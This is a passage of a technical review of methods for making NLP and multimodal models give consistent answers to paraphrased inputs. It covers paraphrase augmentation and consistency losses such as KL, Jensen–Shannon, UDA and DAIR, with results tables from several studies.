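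SCPN augmentation removed about a quarter of the broken examples on SST and two-fifths on SICK. Back-translation removed almost none on SST, which Iyyer and colleagues attribute to its lack of syntactic variety. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the model trained on back-translations was also tested on back-translations, which have just as little variety. It also doesn't explain why back-translation removed 45% of the broken examples on SICK.

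Part of the difference may come from back-translations that changed the meaning. Among those that had changed a correct prediction, crowd workers found more whose correct label had also changed on SST than on SICK. A classifier that rightly changes its answer in these cases is still counted as failing, and better training data would not fix that.

Ribeiro and colleagues reported much larger gains with replacement rules. They kept only the rules that at least 20 of their 26 expert judges accepted, which left 4 for questions about images and 16 for sentiment. They applied these rules to the training data and retrained each model on the original and rewritten examples together. They then applied the same rules to validation examples that the model had answered correctly and counted how many answers became wrong.

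After retraining, the flip rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about images and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment. The error rate on the unmodified validation data rose from 44.4% to 45.7% for images and fell from 22.1% to 21.3% for sentiment. These changes are no larger than those from retraining with a different random seed.

These rules are fixed text replacements, so the retrained models had already been trained on the exact edits in the test, applied to other sentences. In an earlier part of the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people had written harder rewordings to fool the models, such as changing "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?", but the retraining experiment did not include them.

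Gan and Ng reworded SQuAD questions in ways closer to how a user might. Their generator rewrites a question to include a suggested word or phrase from PPDB, a large database of paraphrased words and phrases. For the test set, they kept at most one close paraphrase per question, and only if two crowd workers both accepted it as equivalent to the original. This left 1,062 questions. They chose these without querying the reading comprehension models, so they did not select for rewordings on which a particular model failed.

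Gan and Ng tested BERT and two older recurrent systems, DrQA and BiDAF, and all three did worse on the paraphrases. BERT's exact match score fell from 83.62 to 79.85. They then paraphrased training questions in the same way, but with a looser similarity threshold and no human check, and added 25,000 of these paraphrases, chosen at random, to the training data. After retraining, BERT scored 80.89 on the paraphrased test questions. This net gain of 11 questions out of 1,062 recovered a little over a quarter of the drop.

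They also wrote a harder test set by hand. For each question, they looked in the passage for a wrong answer of the right type and reworded the question with words that appeared near that answer. One original question was about the year *Doctor Who* was first shown in HDTV, which was 2009. The same passage includes the statement that episodes "have been televised since 1963". When they reworded the question as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model answered 1963.

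Gan and Ng built a separate set of 25,000 training paraphrases for this test. This time the suggested phrases came from sentences in the passage that mentioned a name, date or other entity of the same type as the answer. The table shows exact match scores for both experiments.

| Test set | Model | Original wording | Reworded, before retraining | Reworded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
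| 1,062 close paraphrases | BERT | 83.62 | 79.85 | 80.89 |
| | DrQA | 67.33 | 65.25 | 67.33 |
| | BiDAF | 67.80 | 63.84 | 66.20 |
| 56 adversarial questions | BERT | 82.14 | 57.14 | 69.64 |
| | DrQA | 71.43 | 39.29 | 41.07 |
| | BiDAF | 75.00 | 30.36 | 39.29 |

The adversarial set has only 56 questions, so each is worth 1.8 points. After retraining, BERT answers seven more questions correctly, a gain of 12.5 points, while BiDAF answers five more and DrQA one more. The 95% confidence interval for BERT's score after retraining is about 57% to 80%.

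Retraining slightly lowered exact match on the full SQuAD development set, by 0.2 to 0.3 points with the ordinary paraphrases and by 0.7 to 1.4 points with the adversarial ones. Gan and Ng do not give the retrained models' scores on the original wording of the test questions, so it is impossible to tell how much the gap in scores between the two wordings narrowed. DrQA's score on the paraphrases rose to exactly what it had been on the originals before retraining, but its score on the originals may also have changed.

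### The match between training and test paraphrases

All three studies drew their training and test rewordings from closely related sources. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same rules for both, and Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates. Iyyer and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment "only shows robustness to the set of templates used by SCPN". They expected more templates, chosen to suit the task, to help with a wider range of rewordings, but did not test this.

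Gan and Ng's adversarial test was a partial exception, since people wrote its questions and a machine wrote the training paraphrases, but both borrowed words from near a wrong answer. Gan and Ng did not report testing each retrained model on the other test set, so their results don't show whether training on ordinary paraphrases helps against misleading ones, or the reverse. Developers would need to know this if they can't predict how users will phrase their questions.

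Two later studies trained classifiers on paraphrases from one generator and tested them on paraphrases from another. Huang and Chang trained BERT-era classifiers on paraphrases from SynPG and attacked them with five SCPN rewrites per test example. *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (Huang, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test and added a new generator, AMRPG. SynPG can mix up who did what. Given "The dog chased the cat on the street", it produced a sentence in which the cat chased the dog. AMRPG works from a graph of the sentence's meaning, which records that the dog did the chasing.

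The studies used SST-2 (a two-class version of SST), MRPC (paraphrase detection) and RTE (entailment). Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by the share of broken examples.

| Training data | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: original only | 91.9% / 46.7% | 84.1% / 52.8% | 63.2% / 58.3% |
| 2021: with SynPG | 88.9% / 39.6% | 80.1% / 35.5% | 60.7% / 33.9% |
| 2022: original only | 92.2% / 38.8% | 83.3% / 52.9% | 62.1% / 58.1% |
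| 2022: with SynPG | 91.5% / 38.5% | 80.6% / 42.2% | 61.7% / 40.3% |
| 2022: with AMRPG | 91.6% / 36.7% | 80.6% / 38.3% | 58.8% / 39.3% |

On MRPC and RTE, the gains carried over from one generator to the other. On SST-2, SynPG augmentation reduced broken examples by about seven points in 2021 but by only 0.3 points in 2022. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points in the 2022 experiment, so the classifier was no more accurate under attack than before. AMRPG did better than SynPG on all three tasks, which suggests that preserving meaning in training paraphrases matters. However, its advantage on RTE was only one point and came with lower clean accuracy.

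The generators used for training and testing were also fairly similar. Both studies trained and tested on different sets of paraphrases with altered syntax, and SynPG, AMRPG and SCPN had all learned from sentences in the same collection, ParaNMT-50M.

### RoParQ and the fine-tuning of large language models

Large language models have seen far more varied phrasing than a classifier trained only on SQuAD or SST, but rewording still changes their answers. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three of the smaller models on paraphrased multiple-choice questions from existing tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase per question.

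Choi selected questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent. The model answered each question's three phrasings with the options in eight orders. A question went into the dataset if the model was right in all eight orders for only one or two of the phrasings. This left 3,134 general knowledge questions and 7,140 mathematics questions, of which 70% went into the training set and 15% into the test set.

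Each fine-tuning example contained the original question and a paraphrase, with an instruction to restate the question and check that the same option was still correct before answering. This goes beyond plain augmentation by teaching the model to make that check as well as to answer reworded questions.

To measure consistency, Choi computes a model's accuracy on each of the three phrasings of a question, takes the standard deviation of the three figures and averages this over all N test questions. The score, XParaCon, is the negative logarithm of that average:

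XParaCon = −log₂[(1/N) Σᵢ SDᵢ].

Higher scores mean more consistency, and an increase of 1 means the average spread has halved. The table gives the scores and the corresponding average spread.

| Model | Subject | Accuracy, before → after | XParaCon, before → after | Average spread, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.186 → 2.629 | 0.220 → 0.162 |
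| | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.924 → 2.316 | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.663 → 2.854 | 0.158 → 0.138 |
| | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.728 → 2.617 | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.848 → 2.920 | 0.139 → 0.132 |
| | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.489 → 4.856 | 0.045 → 0.035 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. The exception was Mistral in mathematics, which became slightly less consistent although its accuracy rose. Llama became more consistent in mathematics, but its accuracy fell by more than five points. A high XParaCon does not imply high accuracy. Before fine-tuning, Mistral had a higher XParaCon than Llama in mathematics but less than half its accuracy.

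The training and test questions were different, but the same two models paraphrased both sets, using the same prompt. RoParQ therefore does not show whether the gains extend to paraphrases by people or by other generators, which was also the main weakness of the 2018 and 2019 studies.

The prompts also differed, which makes it hard to attribute the whole gain to fine-tuning. The original models received an ordinary prompt, while the fine-tuned ones received the longer prompt, which calls for a restatement and a check. For general knowledge, the ordinary prompt also put the answer before the reasoning. Choi does not report how the original models did with the longer prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the instruction alone.

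The selection of questions also favours Llama. Choi picked questions on which the unmodified Llama model was inconsistent, so almost any change to that model would tend to make it look more consistent on them. Llama did have the largest increase in XParaCon on both subjects. This objection applies less to Qwen's gains, but its gain in general knowledge was small.

### Other generators and a control for extra training

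In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a paraphrase generator to reword questions so that they kept their meaning but led a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to wrong answers. They used it to reword factual questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset, paired each rewording with the original answer and fine-tuned a different model, Qwen3-8B, on these pairs. They then tested the fine-tuned model on paraphrases from several generators. Because the paraphrases targeted another model's weaknesses and stayed fixed during fine-tuning, the method is still augmentation in this respect.

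The test used up to eight paraphrases per question from each of four generators. The table shows robust accuracy over these paraphrases. PopQA is a set of factual questions not used in the fine-tuning.

| Source of test paraphrases | SimpleQuestions, before → after | PopQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 (used in training) | 6.1% → 16.9% | 3.8% → 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
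| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 7.9% → 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 9.2% → 12.9% |

The improvement was about as large on paraphrases from the other generators as on those from the training generator. It came mostly from the model answering more consistently across phrasings. On SimpleQuestions with the training generator's paraphrases, the share of questions the model answered correctly in at least one phrasing fell from 38.3% to 35.4% after fine-tuning, but the share of those questions it answered correctly in every phrasing rose from 16% to 48%.

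However, all four generators are language models, and three of them belong to the Qwen family. The experiment also had no control model trained on the same questions in their original wording. Ordinary fine-tuning on SimpleQuestions could have made the answers more stable by teaching the model what kinds of fact the dataset covers and how to phrase the answers.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots, did include such a control. The study used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The model's developers had fine-tuned it on ten simulated tasks, each with a single fixed instruction. It succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with those instructions and in 47.6% with paraphrases of them.

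Li and colleagues trained the model further on the same demonstrations but with 210 paraphrased instructions. In one version every training example had a paraphrase, and in another about half did. The control received the same amount of further training with the original instructions. The last column of the table covers paraphrases with polite phrases and filler words, a style that none of the models saw in training.

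| Further training | Original instructions | Paraphrases seen in training | New paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Original instructions only (control) | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Half paraphrases | 82.4% | 78.4% | – |
| All paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The control barely improved on paraphrases, so extra training cannot explain the gain. Both it and the fully augmented model lost a few points on the original instructions, which suggests that the extra training, not the paraphrases, caused the loss. Using paraphrases for every example gave a score five points higher on reworded instructions than using them for half, but with 250 attempts per condition, this difference could be due to chance.

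This setting is much easier than question answering in one respect, because the robot faced the same ten tasks in training and testing and only had to match a new phrasing to a task it had trained on. A reading comprehension model has to handle new wording in questions that did not appear in its training data in any form. Li and colleagues also collected no new instructions from people; these came from a language model, as the training paraphrases did. On instructions with typos and irregular capitalisation, which the augmented training did not include, the model's success rate was still 6.8 points below its rate on the original wording, down from a gap of 28.8 points before the training.

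## Loss terms that penalise different answers to paraphrases

A consistency loss compares the model's outputs for two phrasings, which paraphrase augmentation never does. Much of the early work used this loss to learn from unlabelled text, which is usually far more plentiful than labelled text, and so train accurate classifiers with very few labels. Fewer experiments tested whether the loss makes answers more stable than augmentation with the same paraphrases does, and their results are mixed.

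### The distance between two outputs

Let p be the model's probability distribution over the possible answers for the original input, and q its distribution for the paraphrase. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a review probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for positive and negative, and gives its paraphrase (0.6, 0.4). With natural logarithms,

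KL(p ‖ q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23,

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31.

The two values differ because KL weights each log ratio by the probabilities of the first distribution. KL(p ‖ q) also grows without limit as q's probability for an answer approaches zero, if p gives that answer a nonzero probability.

Symmetric KL removes the dependence on order by averaging the two values, which gives 0.27 here. Some papers add them instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

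JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

In the example, m is (0.75, 0.25) and the divergence is about 0.06. The divergence is at most log 2 (about 0.69), so one badly mismatched pair cannot dominate a training step.

None of these measures uses the correct label. If the review is positive and the classifier gives (0.1, 0.9) for both phrasings, the consistency loss is zero, although the cross-entropy loss is 2.3 for each. The measures are also only loosely related to the flip rate. Outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) give different labels, but the KL divergence between them is only 0.0008. Outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) give the same label, but their divergence is almost 300 times as large. Minimising a consistency loss therefore mostly corrects large shifts in confidence, whether or not they change the answer.

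### The full objective and the direction of the gradient

The training objective is the supervised loss plus λ times the consistency loss. Xie and colleagues call their version unsupervised data augmentation, or UDA. Each training step uses a small batch of labelled examples and a larger batch of unlabelled ones:

L(θ) = mean over labelled (x, y) of [−log p(y | x)] + λ · mean over unlabelled x of [−Σᵢ p̃ᵢ log qᵢ].

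Here p̃ is the output for an unlabelled text and q is the output for a rewritten version, such as a back-translation. The second term is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which equals KL(p̃ ‖ q) plus the entropy of p̃. UDA treats p̃ as a constant, so the term has the same gradient as the KL divergence. Most of the UDA experiments set λ to 1.

Treating p̃ as a constant also means that the gradient flows only through the paraphrase. If z_k is the score that the model turns into the paraphrase's probability q_k for answer k, the derivative of the consistency term with respect to z_k is q_k − p̃_k. In the example this is −0.3 for positive and +0.3 for negative, so a training step raises the paraphrase's positive score and lowers its negative one. This helps if the review is positive, but if it is negative, the step moves the paraphrase's output towards the original's, which is worse.

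Symmetric KL sends gradients through both outputs, so they move towards each other. This makes sense when neither phrasing is more reliable. Stopping the gradient through the original's output suits machine-made paraphrases, which contain more errors than the originals. The original's output can still change during training, because both outputs depend on the same parameters.

UDA adjusts for poor targets in two further ways. Confidence masking drops an unlabelled example from the consistency term if the highest probability in p̃ is below a threshold. Sharpening makes the target more confident by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In their image experiments, Xie and colleagues used thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 and a τ of 0.4, which would turn a target of (0.6, 0.4) into (0.73, 0.27).

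Sharpening the target produces a gradient even when the paraphrase's output already matches the original's, which pushes the model to be more confident. Masking avoids targets that are little better than guesses, but a threshold of 0.8 would exclude the (0.6, 0.4) output. Inputs with such outputs lie near the boundary between two answers, where a rewording can most easily flip the prediction. A high threshold therefore removes many of the examples that matter most for paraphrase invariance.

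### Matching losses or hidden features

In some methods for interpreting user commands, the consistency term compares raw scores instead of probabilities. In others, it compares hidden features, the vectors that the network computes on the way to its answer. If h(x) is such a vector, the penalty could be ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖². Matching hidden features is stricter than matching answers, since later layers can map different vectors to the same output.

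Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, match the losses. Their method, DAIR, minimises

½ℓ + ½ℓ′ + λ(√ℓ − √ℓ′)²,

where ℓ is the loss on the original and ℓ′ the loss on the altered version, each computed with its own correct label. If both have the same label, equal losses mean that the model gives the correct answer the same probability in both cases. With more than two possible answers, it can still divide the remaining probability differently.

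The square roots make the penalty weak early in training, when losses are high. Losses of 2.0 and 2.4 give a penalty of 0.02, whereas losses of 0 and 0.4 give 0.4. The plain difference |ℓ − ℓ′| would be 0.4 in both cases. The model can therefore learn the task first, and the pressure to treat the two versions alike grows as its loss on the originals falls.

DAIR needs labels, so it cannot learn from unlabelled text, but it also works when the alteration changes the correct answer. Huang and colleagues tested this on a dialogue system that keeps track of what a user has asked for. They scrambled place names in the training dialogues, so that "cambridge" might become "bmcedrgia", and changed the correct output to match. Another test used edited photographs. For example, removing one of two zebras changes the answer to "How many zebras are there in the picture?" from 2 to 1. The last column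 of the table shows the share of correctly answered originals for which the model was also right on the edited version.

| Training | Dialogue accuracy, original names | Dialogue accuracy, new names | Accuracy on edited images | Consistency on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 54.8% | 48.4% | 45.9% | 57.9% |
| Augmentation | 59.2% | 53.1% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| Augmentation and KL | 51.2% | 40.5% | 48.2% | 34.8% |
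| Augmentation and DAIR | 60.0% | 56.1% | 49.8% | 71.6% |

The KL term did harm because it trained the model to give the same output for both versions when the correct outputs differed. Neither test used paraphrases, but the same problem arises when a paraphrase generator drops a "not", because the KL term then trains the model to ignore negation. DAIR would avoid this only if someone noticed the error and supplied the new sentence's correct label.

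### UDA's accuracy with twenty labels

UDA's best-known result is on IMDB film reviews. Xie and colleagues used only 20 labelled reviews, along with the rest of the training set stripped of its labels and IMDB's additional unlabelled reviews. The table shows test error rates for four starting points.

| Starting point | Without UDA | With UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with random weights | 43.27% | 25.23% |
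| BERT-base | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT-large | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| BERT-large, further pretrained on the reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

The 4.20% error is slightly lower than the 4.51% of a BERT-large model trained on all 25,000 labels. The consistency loss accounts for only part of the improvement, since further pretraining had already reduced the error from 11.72% to 6.50%. On harder tasks, UDA closed less of the gap to models trained on all the labels. With 2,500 labelled Yelp reviews and five possible star ratings, it reduced the further pretrained model's error only from 32.39% to 32.08%, while BERT-large trained on 650,000 labels reached 29.32%.

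With so few labels, a model can memorise the labelled examples long before it has learned from the unlabelled ones. To slow this down, Xie and colleagues temporarily dropped a labelled example from the loss when the model's probability for the correct label exceeded a threshold, which they raised during training. For a randomly initialised transformer on the five-star Yelp task, UDA had an error of 41.35% with the best schedule and 50.81% without one. The same model had an error of 50.80% without UDA, so UDA helped here only with a schedule.

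These are all error rates on ordinary test sets. Xie and colleagues did not reword the test reviews, so they measured accuracy, not paraphrase invariance. A model with 4.20% error could still change its answer on many rewordings.

Their comparison of rewriting methods also gives a reason for doubt. On the five-star Yelp task, back-translation reduced the error from 50.80% to 41.35%. Replacing words with random ones, which does not produce paraphrases, reduced it to 43.38%, nearly four-fifths of the gain from back-translation.

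Lowell and colleagues followed this up in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) by comparing back-translation with random replacement, which swaps each word for a random word from the vocabulary with 30% probability. They gave BERT ten labelled examples per class and repeated each experiment with five different sets of examples. On three sentiment datasets (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon), random replacement did at least as well as back-translation.

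On a fourth dataset, the task was to decide whether a medical treatment had increased, decreased or not significantly changed an outcome. Random replacement raised F1 by 6 points over ordinary training, and back-translation lowered it by 7.5. Lowell and colleagues suggest that the translation systems failed on scientific text, which they had not seen in training.

Applying the consistency loss to the labelled examples alone gave between 20% and 48% of the improvement from the full unlabelled set on the sentiment datasets, so the benefit does not come only from extra text. But the choice of labelled examples had a large effect. On Amazon reviews, accuracy under ordinary training varied by 17.8 points between the best and worst of the five labelled sets.

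A review with 30% of its words replaced at random is often ungrammatical and can lose part of its meaning. If training on such text raises accuracy as much as training on back-translations does, the gain is weak evidence that the model has learned to handle paraphrases. More likely, the loss discourages the model from relying on any single word and lets it learn from unlabelled reviews which texts belong together.

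### Tagging words and entities

Some tasks require a label for every word, such as marking the names of people and organisations. Lowell and colleagues extended the consistency loss to these tasks by averaging the KL divergence over the n words of a sentence:

(1/n) Σⱼ KL(p(yⱼ | x) ‖ p(yⱼ | x′)).

A loss that compares outputs word by word requires word j of the rewrite to have the same label as word j of the original. Back-translation breaks this correspondence. If "Aberdeen manager Roy Aitken said" became "Roy Aitken, the manager of Aberdeen, said", the loss would compare the output for "Aberdeen", an organisation, with the output for "Roy", part of a person's name. An entity-level loss would instead find each name in both sentences and compare the outputs for that name. It could handle changes in word order, as long as the names were still recognisable.

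Lowell and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing words one at a time, which keeps word positions unchanged. For each selected word, the procedure sampled one of BERT's ten most probable replacements in that context. Some replacements no longer matched the original labels. In one sentence, the procedure changed the name "Antoine" to "he", which is not a named entity.

BERT's replacements improved results on news text and on one of two scientific datasets, and did better than random words. On the other scientific dataset, training with unlabelled text lowered F1 by 3.4 points with BERT's replacements and by 6.3 with random ones. Lay workers labelled that dataset's training data, while doctors labelled its test data, and the lay workers tended to mark longer phrases. Lowell and colleagues suggest that the consistency loss made the model rely more on context, which spread these labelling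 errors further.

### Other divergences and harder rewrites

KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each member has the form

D(q, p) = Σᵢ pᵢ g(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. Choosing g(t) = −log t gives KL(p ‖ q), and g(t) = (√t − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance, Σᵢ(√qᵢ − √pᵢ)². Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, compared KL, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon as consistency losses for BERT-base.

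They added a vector of length 0.001 to each word's embedding, instead of using paraphrases, and penalised the change in output. In one version the vector was random, and in the other a search found the direction that changed the output most. The table shows the average gain in points over ordinary training. The last column covers test sets designed to mislead, such as reading passages with an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it.

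| Noise and divergence | Test data like the training data | New subject or style | Misleading test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, KL | +0.7 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Random, squared Hellinger | +0.9 | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| Random, Jensen–Shannon | +1.1 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| Searched, KL | +1.4 | +1.0 | +6.8 |
| Searched, squared Hellinger | +1.6 | +1.7 | +5.1 |
| Searched, Jensen–Shannon | +1.8 | +2.6 | +4.4 |

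Every version improved on ordinary training, but no divergence was best in every case. With noise found by search, Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the largest gain on ordinary data and data from new domains, but the smallest on the misleading test sets.

The mathematics gives a reason not to read too much into the differences. Cheng and colleagues show that when the probabilities change by small amounts δᵢ, each of these divergences is approximately

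(g″(1)/2) Σᵢ δᵢ²/pᵢ.

Only the constant in front of the sum depends on g, so for small changes, switching to another divergence has much the same effect as changing λ. Cheng and colleagues tried only three values of λ for each divergence, so some of the differences may come from how well those values suited each one. The choice of divergence matters more for paraphrases that change the output a great deal, where Jensen–Shannon stays bounded and KL does not.

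Searching for the most damaging change had a clearer benefit on the misleading test sets. Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, applied the same idea to whole words. For each sentence, their method works as follows:

1. It picks a quarter of the words at random.
2. A masked language model proposes ten replacements for each one.
3. The method estimates how much each replacement would increase the divergence between the two outputs, and makes the one with the highest estimate.

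The estimate for replacing word w with w′ is (e(w′) − e(w)) · g, where e gives a word's embedding and g is the gradient of the divergence with respect to e(w). Before any replacement, however, the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Park and colleagues solve this by sharpening the original's output. In their topic classification experiments, sharpening turns an output of (0.6, 0.4) into about (0.69, 0.31). The sharpened output differs from the unsharpened one, so the gradient is not zero. Following this gradient leads to words that make the model less confident of its current answer.

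With ten labelled examples per class, accuracy in classifying news by topic was 79.4% for ordinary BERT training, 83.8% for UDA and 86.2% for replacements chosen by search. Choosing replacements at random from the same ten candidates gave 83.8%, so the search added 2.4 points. With 2,500 labelled examples per class, it added only half a point.

The search uses the model's own output in place of a label, so it works on unlabelled text. But it does not distinguish a replacement that changes the output while keeping the meaning from one that reverses the meaning. A masked language model can propose either kind, and a reversal is likely to change the output more. The risk of changing the correct label is small in topic classification, because few single words change the topic, but it would be greater in sentiment classification.

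### Training for consistent facts on ParaRel

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured consistency directly, on kinds of fact they had left out of training. They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, "X originally aired on Y" and "X premiered on Y" are paraphrases. They filled in X and had the model choose Y from a list of possible answers. Their consistency score is the share of pattern pairs for which the model chooses the same answer, right or wrong.

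BERT-large scored 61.1%. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with "Madagascar".

To improve consistency, Elazar and colleagues continued BERT-base's pretraining with two losses. The first, a consistency loss, summed KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) over every pair of patterns for the same fact. They computed it only over the list of possible answers, to leave the rest of the vocabulary largely unaffected. The second was BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words, applied to the same patterns.

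Training used three relations: a work's original language, the network that first broadcast it, and what something is named after. Choosing settings used three more, and testing used the remaining 25. The last column of the table gives the share of facts that the model got right with every pattern.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
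| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Word prediction only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Both losses, consistency over the whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Training on word prediction alone is close to plain augmentation, since the model sees the same reworded patterns but its outputs are never compared. This training raised consistency by 2.7 points, and the consistency loss added another 3.1. The test relations had their own patterns and facts, so the model had not simply memorised which phrasings go together.

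The improvement did not carry over to question answering. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned the more consistent model on SQuAD and tested it on Gan and Ng's paraphrased questions, where it did about as well as ordinary BERT. Either the fine-tuning overwrote what the model had learned, or consistency in completing short factual sentences does little to help a model find an answer in a passage.

Elazar and colleagues also examined BERT's hidden vectors for the blank and found that they grouped mainly by sentence pattern, not by the subject of the fact. This was true even for the capital-city relation, on which BERT-large's answers were highly consistent. For all but one of the models they tested, the strength of this grouping had almost no correlation with consistency. A model can evidently give the same answer from different hidden vectors, so a loss that forces those vectors together may constrain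 the model more than necessary.

### Collapse to a constant answer

In the ParaRel experiment, training with only the consistency loss produced by far the most consistent of the trained models, but also the least accurate. Its accuracy was 16.9%, compared with 24.4% for always giving each relation's most common answer. Without a supervised term, the loss did not penalise outputs that ignored the input.

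Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. Given a chest X-ray, the model might answer "Yes" with high confidence to "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) but lean towards "No" for "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray. They first trained it with symmetric KL alone. Within one pass through the training data, it answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance.

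They then added the cross-entropy loss on both phrasings, with equal weight. Rewording changed the answer to 23 of 158 yes-or-no questions (14.6%) before training and 7 (4.4%) after. The average change in the log-odds of "Yes" fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On X-rays from another hospital dataset, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

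A supervised term may not prevent collapse if λ is too large. Suppose half the correct answers in a dataset are "Yes". A model that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) has a cross-entropy loss of log 2, or 0.69, and a consistency loss of zero. A useful model might average a cross-entropy loss of 0.35 and a consistency loss of 0.05, for a total of 0.35 + 0.05λ. Once λ exceeds about 6.9, the constant model has the lower total loss, although gradient descent will not necessarily find it.

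The form of the penalty matters too. When Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 6s from 9s, a penalty on the plain difference in losses reduced it to random guessing at large λ, but DAIR's square-root version did not. Even with DAIR, in a test on an existing dataset of photographs with an irrelevant object edited out, a larger λ raised consistency to as much as 98% but lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points.

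Measuring consistency and accuracy together reveals a complete collapse, but a partial one can be harder to notice if the model can often guess the answer from other information, such as the image. Li and colleagues tested for this in their robot study by giving the model an instruction for a different task in the same scene. A model that had stopped using the instruction would still complete the original task. The model without further training did so in 2.4% of attempts and the model trained on paraphrases in 2.8%, so the robustness gained from augmentation did not come from ignoring the instruction.

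### Comparisons with plain augmentation

Adding a consistency loss usually involves training on paraphrases as well, so a fair test needs a control trained on the same paraphrases without the consistency term. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not include this control. Their cross-entropy term already trained the model to answer both phrasings correctly. This is paraphrase augmentation, and it may account for much of the drop in how often answers changed between phrasings.

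Huang and colleagues included such controls, though for altered images. When an irrelevant object was edited out of a photograph, the model's answer changed in 8.6% of cases after ordinary training and 7.5% after augmentation. Adding a KL term reduced this to 7.1%, and DAIR reduced it to 6.3%. Accuracy stayed between 64.2% and 64.8%.

Their experiments with rotated handwritten digits suggest when to expect a benefit. Both DAIR and KL improved on augmentation alone when the training images were rotated by up to 30 degrees and the test images by any angle. Neither did when the training images also covered every rotation, because the model had already learned all it needed for the test from augmentation. By analogy, a consistency loss should help most when the training paraphrases cover only some of the ways people will reword an input, though rotations are much simpler than paraphrases and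 the result may not carry over.

The robot study, from October 2026, most directly compares augmentation with and without a consistency loss. Augmentation alone removed the 38-point drop in performance on reworded instructions. Li and colleagues then added a consistency term. For each training example, the model processed the same camera image with the original instruction and with a paraphrase. The supervised loss weighted both instructions equally, and the consistency term added λ times the symmetric KL divergence between the two distributions over robot movements.

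| Training | Original instructions | Paraphrases seen in training | New paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paraphrases, no consistency term | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Half paraphrases, no consistency term | 82.4% | 78.4% | – |
| Both phrasings with symmetric KL, λ = 1 | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Compared with using a paraphrase for every example, the consistency term changed the success rate by +2.8 points on the original instructions, −2.0 on the training paraphrases and −2.4 on new ones. Each 95% confidence interval includes zero and extends more than 7 points in one direction, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one. When given the wrong instruction, the model with the consistency term also completed the original task slightly more often, in 4.8% of attempts, which is worse.

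The term brought the outputs closer together, reducing their divergence from 6.62 per movement component before training to 0.06 at the end. But augmentation had already left almost no gap in success between original and reworded instructions, so the loss had little to improve. The loss helped on ParaRel, where training on the reworded patterns alone left consistency at 60.9% and so left much more room for improvement.

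## Adversarial training on rewrites that fool the model

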